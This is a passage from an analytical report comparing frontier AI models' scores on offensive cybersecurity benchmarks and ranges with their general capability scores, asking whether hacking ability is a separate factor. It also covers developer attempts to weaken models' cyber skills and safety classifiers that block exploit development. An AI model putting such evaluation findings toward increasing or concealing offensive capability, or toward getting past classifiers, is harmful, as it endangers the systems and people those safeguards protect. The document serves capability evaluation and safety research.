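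| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 162.0 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | 163.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | 163.7 | −1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 165.3 | +1.4 |

Most of these models are behind the trend line because it follows only record-holders, including the Pro versions that OpenAI sells alongside its standard models, such as GPT-5.5 Pro, which has an ECI of 161.7. The trend values after 9 June are extrapolations.

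GPT-5.5 is the only model here that can be placed on both trends. It is about 3 months ahead on cyber and about 1.2 months behind on the general index, so its cyber surplus is a little over 4 months, or about 5 ECI points. Part of this surplus may come from the Pro versions, which raise the general trend line and may not have raised the cyber one. Without them, seven models set general records between March 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.5 is about 0.4 months ahead of a straight line through those seven, which reduces its surplus to about 2.6 months.

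If the errors in the two indices are independent, the smaller estimate of GPT-5.5's surplus on hacking tests has a 90% interval of about −0.3 to 5.5 months, and the larger one about 1.3 to 7.1. These intervals don't include any error in the trend lines. GPT-5.5 is probably somewhat better at hacking tests than its general score predicts, but the size of the surplus depends on a choice of trend line that has nothing to do with hacking.

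A cyber surplus in one model also doesn't show that cyber ability is a separate factor. GPT-5.5's surplus could come from coding or agentic skill, which the general ECI measures only in part.

### Mythos Preview's missing general score

Mythos Preview has the largest cyber lead, but Epoch's general table has no row for it, so Epoch's data doesn't directly show its surplus. Commentators disagree about its general ability. R&D World describes a post in which Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, used the ECI to present the model as a fairly incremental step up from earlier generations. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that it jumped on general measures as well. The post cites Anthropic's report that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours, but acknowledges that Mythos Preview could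 be an outlier.

Whether this model's cyber ability exceeds its general capability depends almost entirely on which reading is correct. If it made eight months of general progress in two, and its predecessor was on trend, it would be about 6 months ahead of the general trend. Almost all of the 7-month cyber lead that Epoch reports would then reflect general capability. If Naam is right and the model was near the general trend, the cyber surplus is about 7 months, or 8 ECI points, which is larger than any estimate from the GPT-5.5 comparison.

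Anthropic has its own index of general capability. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos Preview, explains that the company adapted Epoch's method and combined internal benchmarks with external ones. The index can score a model that few outsiders have tested, but its values aren't interchangeable with Epoch's. An analyst would also need to know whether the internal benchmarks include hacking tests before using the index as a control.

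Claude Fable 5 can be used to estimate Mythos 5's cyber surplus indirectly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on the same day as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and covered both in a single system card. Fable 5 was 0.4 months ahead of the general trend, with an interval from about 2 months behind to 3 months ahead. The trend line includes Fable 5 as its last point, which slightly narrows the gap. Mythos Preview's 7-month cyber lead in April would have shrunk to 5 months by the time Mythos 5 was released two months later. According to Epoch, Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests, so its lead would be slightly more than 5 months. If Fable 5 is a fair guide to Mythos 5's general ability, Mythos 5 has a cyber surplus of around 5 months.

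This is the best public evidence for a large surplus, but Anthropic may have made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than their cyber skills. The lower end of the cyber interval, 3 months in April, would also leave only about 1 month by June.

Even a surplus of 5 months would not show that the extra ability is specific to security. Claude models already do better at software engineering than expected from their general scores, and building an exploit takes a lot of programming, so the coding-or-agentic hypothesis also predicts a cyber surplus for Anthropic's models. All the benchmarks in Epoch's software engineering index are also in the general index, so the coding surplus looks smaller than it would against a general index without coding tests.

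### AISI's expert tasks

The Cyber ECI combines results from many organisations and harnesses. AISI's capture-the-flag suite avoids that problem because AISI ran every model with the same simple agent. Only the suite's expert level still separates the leading models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the tasks one level down, and that all current frontier models had been solving every basic task since at least February.

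| Model | Expert tasks solved | Log-odds | General ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.91 | 158.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 0.78 | no value |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0.10 | 156.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | −0.06 | 155.9 |

Among the three models with a general ECI, cyber scores rise with ECI in an almost exactly straight line, with a slope of 0.36 log-odds per ECI point and no residual larger than 0.03. Opus 4.7 fits the line as well as the others, even though Anthropic had tried to hold back its cyber skills during training. On this line, a model with a general ECI of about 158.3 would match Mythos Preview's score. The general trend was about 159.5 on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so on these tasks it could be an ordinary frontier model with no extra cyber ability.

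Given the size of the errors, the scores fall this close to a line partly by luck. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105, as they would if AISI ran 21 tasks five times each. In that case, GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is three successful runs out of 105, which fits The Decoder's statement that the gap is within the margin of error. With 21 tasks, the standard error on each score could be as high as 10 or 11 percentage points if models tend to solve a task every time or never. An error that large is about half a unit of log-odds, so it would hide a real cyber surplus worth a full ECI point at this slope.

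In AISI's tests, the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Both models averaged about 22 steps. The Mythos checkpoint could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI notes that it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, so the failure isn't evidence of weakness at attacking industrial equipment.

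The newer checkpoint, which could also finish "Cooling Tower", completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it later. By then GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by this much by chance more than a third of the time. Because the newer and older checkpoints belong to the same model and share most of their training, general scores for both would show whether cyber skill rose by itself in the last stage of training or along with other skills.

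### What the autumn models add

GPT-6 Astra made some of the largest gains yet on cyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading cyber model. In OpenAI's own tests without production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI also reports that Astra succeeded on 42.4% of ExploitGym.

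Astra's general ECI is also about 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so some of this improvement was to be expected. If general capability explained a model's whole improvement on a cyber test, the test's slope would equal the model's gain in log-odds divided by its gain in general ECI. The table uses Fable 5's ECI in place of Mythos 5's, and its ExploitGym scores are corrected for flaws that may not be exploitable.

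| Comparison | Cyber test | Scores | Gain in log-odds | Gain in general ECI | Slope needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | AISI expert tasks | 52.4% to 71.4% | 0.82 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 | CyScenarioBench | 16.6% to 36.7% | 1.07 | 4.8 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 | OSS-Fuzz crashes | 61.5% to 80% | 0.92 | 4.8 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber | 15.0% to 38.1% | 1.24 | 5.9 | 0.21 |
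| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym | 20.6% to 65.2% | 1.98 | 8.3 | 0.24 |

OSS-Fuzz is a private Anthropic test in which a model has to find a flaw in software and at least crash the program. Four of the five slopes are close to the 0.21 slope of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which don't test hacking. A benchmark whose scores rise steeply with general capability would show such large jumps in raw counts even without a separate cyber factor.

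If the slope on CyScenarioBench is 0.23, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, with general ECIs of 153.1 and 152.6, should each have succeeded about 6% of the time. Both scored 0%, but a model with a true success rate of 6% would fail 20 attempts in a row more than a quarter of the time, so these scores are compatible with general capability alone explaining cyber performance. With the same slope, Mythos Preview's score of 29.2% would require a general ECI of about 161, only a little above trend for April.

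ExploitGym's results fit the general-only hypothesis less well. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, although the two are only 3.7 ECI points apart. Even at the steepest slope in the table, Opus 4.6 should have exploited about 35. The shortfall is also some evidence against the coding explanation, because Claude models are better at software engineering than their general scores predict, and that skill doesn't seem to have carried over to exploitation in early 2026. Other explanations are possible, such as a harness that suited one model better or a tendency to stop early.

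AISI's newest cyber range, "Zero Energy", simulates the company network of a secure research firm and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12 of its attempts.

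Going from no successes to all successes in one generation doesn't quite rule out gradual general progress. Eleven successes out of eleven are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, and if GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts, 12 failures are compatible with a rate as high as 22%. Rising from 22% to 76% over 6 ECI points requires a slope of about 0.4, similar to the slope for AISI's expert tasks. The true slope is probably steeper, but it should be steep on an all-or-nothing test of a long chain of steps, because small gains at every step multiply.

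The models also benefited from their starting position. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but no login credentials. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair only if that model had the same extra access.

According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, cyber progress outran AISI's forecasts more than once during the year, even though the institute kept raising them. On Epoch's general index, Astra was only 1.4 months ahead of the trend line Epoch had extrapolated. Cyber progress therefore exceeded the specialists' forecasts by more than general progress exceeded a simple trend line. This might be a sign that hacking skill is improving faster than general capability, but forecasting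 when a model would beat the "Zero Energy" simulation also meant guessing how hard the simulation was. AISI's forecast could have been wrong even if its view of cyber progress was right.

### Two curves with similar slopes

AISI also compares models' cyber and software skills using time horizons, the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability. To measure the length of its cyber tasks, it timed experts on just over a third of its capture-the-flag tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cyber horizon was 16 minutes.

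AISI gives doubling times of 4.7 months for cyber and 4.2 months for software. Over 18 months, these rates multiply the horizon by about 14 for cyber and about 20 for software, so the two curves are similar but not identical. Leaving out any single model kept the cyber doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Parallel curves are weak evidence for or against the three hypotheses, because a slope averages over models and the hypotheses are about how individual models differ from the trend. Two companies could take turns releasing models, with one company's models always two months ahead of the software trend and two months behind the cyber trend, and the other's the reverse. Both curves would have nearly the same doubling time, yet the models that were best at software for their date would be worst at hacking. The doubling times would also match if every model were ahead or behind by the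 same amount on both curves.

Different slopes wouldn't prove that the skills are separate. The cyber curve would rise faster even if both tests depended only on general capability, as long as cyber scores increased more steeply with it. The choice of tasks and models also affects the estimate. AISI's revision of its cyber estimate from 8 months to 4.7 was several times larger than the difference between the cyber and software curves.

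Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in software as well as in cyber, which hints that the same models stand out in both. Including it in METR's software data shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0. The general-only and coding-or-agentic hypotheses both predict this overlap.

AISI can't say how far ahead Mythos Preview was on cyber. The model solved all the longest tasks in the suite every time, so the estimate of its horizon has almost no upper limit. Without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all. Since the size of the cyber lead is unknown, it remains unclear from this evidence whether Mythos Preview's advantage was larger in hacking than in programming.

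## Comparing groups of models

One model's surplus is hard to interpret because it may come from a single harness or a lucky run. Comparing groups of models averages out some of these effects. If hacking scores depend only on general capability, two groups should be as far apart in hacking as they are in general capability. A group that is further behind on hacking tests than on general ones must lack something the general tests don't measure, though this could still be coding or agentic skill.

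Percentage points and log-odds are poor measures of the gap between two groups of models, because the gap depends on how steeply a benchmark's scores rise with general capability. A steep benchmark such as ARC-AGI separates the same two groups much more widely than a shallow one such as WeirdML. A steep hacking test would therefore show a wide gap even if there were no separate cyber factor.

Analysts avoid this problem by measuring the gap in time. They find the earlier model from the stronger group that scored the same as the weaker group's best model, and count the months between the two releases. Neither the slope nor a rescaling of the Cyber ECI affects this lag, because both change how far apart unequal models score but not which models score the same. The lag is a coarse measure, though, because the leading models improve in jumps.

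### How far behind open-weight models are

The obvious groups to compare are open-weight models and closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by about 4 months in general capability since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures hacking ability by applying the Cyber ECI to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier.

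The extra 2–3 months look like a cyber-specific deficit, but they could be another effect of the closed models' cyber surplus described in the previous section, rather than new evidence. Four months before August is April, when GPT-5.5 came out. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview moved ahead of the cyber trend. If the 4-month lag holds for GLM-5.3, the model had caught up with April's closed models on general tests but not on hacking tests.

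In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI directly measured the cyber lag of two earlier open-weight models by testing them on 70 of its shorter cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

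The lags were longer on the cyber ranges. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost 7 months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not a leading cyber model even when it came out. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The two results for GLM-5.2 also differ by only one step between comparison models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out about two and a half months apart. The published lag of 4 to 7 months is the spread between kinds of test, not a margin of error.

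A longer lag on ranges may reflect trouble with long tasks rather than weaker hacking skill. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such a stall could mean the model lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain planning over a long task. Models have shown both weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found models did much worse on a simulated company attack where they had little relevant training data, as in reverse engineering, and where they had to manage several processes at once. Starting GLM-5.2 from step 12 would help separate the two explanations, because a model that only struggles with long tasks should then make progress again.

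CAISI compared one model's general and cyber ability and got the opposite result to Epoch's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches the model's overall capability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so the lag is about 6 months overall and about 4 months in cyber. CAISI fitted separate item response models for overall and cyber capability, with the same slope for every task. The overall scale uses 15 benchmarks, and the report names exactly 15, including four cyber tests, so the overall scale may include those four. If it does, the lag on non-cyber tests alone is probably a little longer than 6 months.

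| Open-weight model | Tester | General lag | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | About 4 months (open-weight models since January) | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Not measured | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on ranges |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | About 8 months | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Not measured | 5 months on short tasks, more than 7 on ranges |

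Combining results from different testers can give opposite answers. Epoch's general lag and AISI's cyber range results together suggest that open-weight models are especially weak at hacking, while CAISI's general lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro and AISI's short tasks suggest that they are relatively good at it. Only the first two rows give general and cyber lags from the same tester, and they differ on which lag is longer.

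The choice of benchmarks affects these comparisons more than sampling error does. CAISI gives DeepSeek V4-Pro an overall score of 800 ± 28 (95% interval), similar to GPT-5 from August 2025. Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, scored 999. At that rate, 28 points is less than a month of progress. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro matched closed models that were only about 2 months old, compared with 8 months on CAISI's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible.

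### Cyber beside software, science and mathematics

CAISI also reports scores by domain. The table below converts GLM-5.2's deficit against three closed models into log-odds. CTF-Archive Diamond is a set of difficult capture-the-flag tasks. PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported problems in public software projects.

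| Benchmark | Domain | Behind Claude Opus 4.8 | Behind GPT-5.5 | Behind Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Cyber | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Cyber | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| PortBench | Software | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The average deficit is 1.0 on the cyber tests, 1.0 on the software tests and 0.3 on the science tests. Because the cyber and software deficits are equal, the deficit doesn't appear to be specific to cyber, though comparing only cyber and science would make it look that way. The coding-or-agentic hypothesis predicts this pattern. The small science deficit may partly reflect shallow slopes or scores close to the real maximum. The three mathematics tests aren't informative here because every model scores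 at least 95% on them.

DeepSeek V4-Pro shows a similar pattern, but its weaknesses extend beyond hacking and coding. In CAISI's results it trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive Diamond, 16 on PortBench and 17 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but it is level or ahead on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. ARC-AGI-2 involves neither hacking nor software engineering, so coding skill can't explain the whole pattern. Models are unlikely to have seen the PortBench or ARC-AGI-2 tasks in training, and V4-Pro's scores on public tests may overstate its ability. The cyber score is less reliable than the others, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest with an item response model. If that calculation drew on scores from other domains, the assumption that hacking follows general capability is partly built into the cyber score.

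CAISI's earlier evaluations showed a similar pattern. In 2025 CAISI found that the gap between DeepSeek's models and the best US model was largest on software engineering and cyber tasks. Later that year it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 33.5 points below GPT-5 on Cybench, but only 3 points below on GPQA and 7 on SWE-Bench Verified.

The gap on Cybench is less impressive beside the other models in the same evaluation. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on every benchmark of the eight except Cybench, where gpt-oss scored 49.5% and Kimi K2 Thinking 40%. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on real web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and Kimi K2 Thinking 50.5%. If gpt-oss were unusually good at hacking, it should have done well on both. GPT-5 also beat Claude Opus 4 by 27 points on Cybench but lost to it by 1 point on CVE-Bench.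 OpenAI's models seem to have had an advantage on Cybench in particular, and someone comparing models on that benchmark alone would have mistaken it for cyber ability.

### Kimi K3 and the models after it

Moonshot's next leading model, Kimi K3, had one of the widest measured gaps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the cyber range "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the range once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. On ExploitBench, it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

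*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the leading US models, a gap of 1.9 in log-odds. At the slopes calculated in the previous section (0.19 to 0.38 per ECI point), this corresponds to 5–10 ECI points, or about 4–9 months of progress. The lower end is close to Epoch's figure for the lag in general capability, so general capability could explain most of the gap, even though the raw scores are far apart.

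The UK AISI and CAISI assessment can't show whether offensive cyber ability is separate from general capability because it includes no general tests. The agencies based Kimi K3's overall cyber estimate on ExploitBench alone, so its interval is wider than those of the other models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, as a possible cause of the gap. Distillation could in principle cause a real cyber-specific deficit, because closed models answer mathematics and programming questions freely but often refuse hacking requests. A developer that trained on their answers would therefore get much less material on hacking.

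GLM-5.3's cyber skills improved without a new base model. In its public description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training. It reports a 50% improvement on its own coding benchmark and more than double GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, and says cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". These are the developer's own figures, and the post-training may have included security tasks. But both models learned from the same pretraining text, so that text can't explain the difference between them.

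Outside estimates of GLM-5.3's position vary a lot. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites a US government estimate that the model is about 4 months behind on cyber, while Epoch estimates 6–7 months. It also reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. In Irregular's tests, however, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. These results again fit an open-weight deficit in long tasks better than a deficit in exploitation itself.

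Some vendor tests show no open-weight deficit. The security firm A Security had models attack newly built web applications, each with 14 planted flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, each found 86%, a difference of about one flaw in 14.

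Refusals can distort results like these. When *Beyond Success Rate* ran Cybench through the developers' commercial services, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 9.4% of its attempts because it refused the other 90.6%, and Claude Fable 5 refused all 117. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 86.4%. Without a correction for refusals, that open-weight model would appear far more capable than two of the strongest closed ones.

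### Reasoning models and security analysis

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding. If every cyber skill followed the same general ability, they should also have done much better on security tests.

*CyberSOCEval* (Bali, Bejean and colleagues, 2025) tests models on two kinds of defensive work. In the malware test, a model reads logs recorded while malicious software ran in an isolated environment and answers 609 multiple-choice questions about the software's behaviour. In the threat-intelligence test, it answers 588 questions about 45 reports on attackers and their methods. An answer counts only if the model selects every correct option and no wrong one, so random guessing scores at most about 4%.

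In tests by Bali and colleagues, models scored about 23–34% on malware and 43–53% on threat intelligence. Larger and newer models tended to do better, which fits a general factor. But the researchers didn't see the "step-change" that reasoning had brought in coding and mathematics, and they suggest that developers may need to train models on security data and examples of security reasoning.

The small gain has other possible explanations. For the main threat-intelligence results, the models read the reports as images, and every model that Bali and colleagues also tried on extracted text did better with text, so difficulty reading the pages could have hidden better reasoning. Reasoning training may also improve mathematics and coding in particular, in which case a reading comprehension test with no security content might have shown the same small gain. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier,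 so the result may not apply to current ones.

### Attack improves more with compute than defence does

*Beyond Success Rate* compares attack and defence more directly by varying test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. It tests offence with Cybench and defence with BOTS v1, an exercise from the software company Splunk in which an agent searches a company's logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack.

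On Cybench, the study rescored completed runs, counting a task as failed if the model had spent more than $0.80 on it. Allowing the full budget raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 10.3, but GPT-5.5's by only 2.6, because it had already solved most of its tasks for $0.80 or less. On BOTS v1, doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, with an interval for the change of −4.9 to +6.9 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash made more than 4,000.

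The contrast is suggestive, but the comparisons cover different budget ranges. DeepSeek improved on attack when the budget rose from $0.80 to $2.10, but not on defence when it rose from $2.10 to $4.20, a range where returns might have shrunk on Cybench too. The study also limited each BOTS v1 run to 250 messages, and 14 of the 93 runs with the larger budget reached that limit, up from 8 with the smaller one.

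Memorization is another problem, because BOTS v1 is old and public. Without tools or logs, GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.0%. A larger budget doesn't help a model that already remembers the answer, so memorization may explain some of the flatness.

Still, offensive skill in these results behaves more like programming than like security knowledge. An agent attacking a system can try something, read the error and try again, so extra attempts often help, as they do when it debugs a program. Interpreting a log depends more on finding the right record and knowing what it means. Among the general-purpose models in these studies, offensive and security analysis skills don't seem to rise together closely enough to form one broad cyber factor. A narrower offensive factor is still possible, but the group comparisons haven't separated it from coding and agentic skill.

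## Models whose developers tried to change their cyber ability

When a developer deliberately raises or lowers a model's cyber ability during training, the results are a different kind of evidence from a comparison of ordinary releases, because the cause is known and its effect should appear in the scores. Burnell and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning raised one factor and lowered another was persuasive for the same reason.

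If hacking ability only follows general capability, a developer can't lower hacking scores much without making the model worse at everything. If it depends on coding or agentic skill, lowering it should also make the model worse at programming or long tasks. If there is a cyber-specific factor, scores on several hacking tests should fall together while general and coding scores remain as high as expected.

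Changing a model's cyber ability without changing its general capability would show that the two can be separated, but not that they vary separately among existing models. A developer could make one model worse at cyber tasks alone even if cyber ability followed general capability perfectly in every other model.

Ideally, a developer would train the same model twice, once with the change and once without, but none of the developers below has published such a pair. The next best method is to compare the model with its predecessor and subtract the change that general progress predicts:

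effect = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) − β × (*G*₂ − *G*₁)

Here *C* is the cyber score in log-odds, *G* is the general ECI, and β is the benchmark's slope. Most of the slopes estimated earlier for cyber tests were between 0.2 and 0.4 per ECI point.

### Claude Opus 4.7

In its release post for Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It didn't describe the methods or estimate how well they had worked. In the same post, Anthropic claimed a notable improvement over Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

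Opus 4.7's general capability is almost exactly on the trend line of Anthropic's own capability index, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi's review of the model's system card. On Epoch's index, the model scores 0.9 points above Opus 4.6.

The cyber scores in the table come from runs without external safeguards. In the Firefox test, the model receives 50 groups of crashes from an older version of the browser's JavaScript engine and has five attempts at each. A working exploit earns full marks, and partial control of the program earns half.

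| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ECI | 155.0 | 155.9 | 157.7 | no value |
| CyberGym | 73.8% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 22.8% | 35.2% or 45.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| ExploitBench (out of 16) | not given | 3.46 | 5.02 | 9.55 |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited | 15 | 7 | not given | 157 |

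The two Firefox figures for Opus 4.7 come from different documents, 45.2% from thezvi and 35.2% from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. Because the two differ by ten points on the same model and test, small differences elsewhere in the table may not be meaningful.

A rise of 0.9 ECI points predicts a gain of about 0.2–0.4 in log-odds. For Opus 4.7, that means a score of 77–80% on CyberGym, partial control in 26–30% of the Firefox attempts, and about 18–21 exploited flaws in ExploitGym. It did worse than predicted on CyberGym and ExploitGym and better on Firefox. An intervention that weakened offensive ability in general should have lowered all three results below the predictions.

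The CyberGym result is the most interesting because Opus 4.7 didn't improve on that test, even though a model that is better at programming should have. Higher scores were possible, since Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both got them. The news site gentic.news calls the flat score a policy choice, which may be right, but the score can't establish it. Given the 90% intervals around the two ECI values, general progress alone could predict a CyberGym score anywhere from about 64% to 88%, so an intervention would have had to lower the score by more than ten points to be clearly visible.

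The low ExploitGym count may partly reflect Opus 4.7's tendency to stop early on that test, which Anthropic may or may not have trained into it. On ExploitBench, urging the model to continue raised its score only from 3.46 to 3.66, while Opus 4.8's rose from 5.02 to 5.45. On that test at least, Opus 4.7 seems to have lacked ability more than persistence.

Two changes unrelated to hacking could also have lowered Opus 4.7's scores. According to Anthropic, the model splits text into tokens differently, so the same input can take up to 1.35 times as many. A limit of 2.5 million tokens, such as AISI's, could then hold as little text as 1.85 million did before. The model also follows instructions more literally, and Anthropic advises users to revise prompts written for earlier models, so a benchmark harness tuned for Opus 4.6 could put Opus 4.7 at a disadvantage. Even so, Opus 4.7 did about as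 well on AISI's expert tasks as its general score predicted.

Cybench can't settle whether Opus 4.7 has less cyber ability than Opus 4.6. thezvi reports 96% for both models, while *Section 3*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports 100% for Opus 4.6 and 96% for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. If *Section 3* is right, Opus 4.7 scored four points lower than Opus 4.6, but that is only one or two of the 35 challenges Anthropic ran.

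### Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards

Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with and without the classifiers used in the public version. These classifiers monitor the model's internal activations and block exchanges that look like prohibited or high-risk use, such as developing exploits. They don't change the model's weights, so its abilities are the same in both conditions.

With the classifiers on, Opus 4.8's CyberGym score fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and it made no progress on any Firefox target. It reached the second of five levels on 4.9% of OSS-Fuzz targets, down from 18.1%.

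The drop on CyberGym is 5.9 in log-odds. At the usual slopes, that is equivalent to 15–30 ECI points, or one to two years of general progress. All of the drop comes from blocking by the classifiers, which also reversed the order of the models, since Opus 4.7 scored 7.1% with them on. Combining these scores with other developers' scores, measured without safeguards, would therefore create a large false cyber factor.

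Blocked requests can't explain Opus 4.7's weaker results, because it was still behind Opus 4.8 on most tests with the classifiers off. The gap reflects a mixture of ability and any reluctance that Anthropic trained into the model. Anthropic's published cyber scores don't separate the two, since they come from the release model with the classifiers off. Anthropic also makes "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, and running those on the same tests would help to separate ability from reluctance.

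Opus 4.8 provides a second way to check whether Anthropic's attempt to reduce hacking ability in Opus 4.7 worked. If it did, and Anthropic didn't repeat it with Opus 4.8, the newer model should have made an unusually large jump. Its rise of 1.8 ECI points predicts gains of about 0.4–0.7 in log-odds. The actual gains were 1.4 for partial control in Firefox, 0.5 on ExploitBench, 0.3 on CyberGym and roughly zero on OSS-Fuzz. These average about 0.55, so there is no sign of a general rebound. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it repeated the attempt with Opus 4.8, and if it did, no rebound would be expected.

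The earlier comparison of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz used Opus 4.8's failure rate (61.5% of targets) as its success rate, which was 38.5%. With the correct figure, the slope needed to explain the step from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 is about 0.39, not 0.19. The test is therefore as steep as AISI's expert tasks, which makes the lack of any gain between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 more surprising.

### Opus 5, which finds flaws better than it exploits them

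Opus 5 came out in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks and that the model's cyber skill probably comes from general improvement. Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on many general evaluations. Its general ECI is 161.6, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5, which again has to stand in for Mythos 5.

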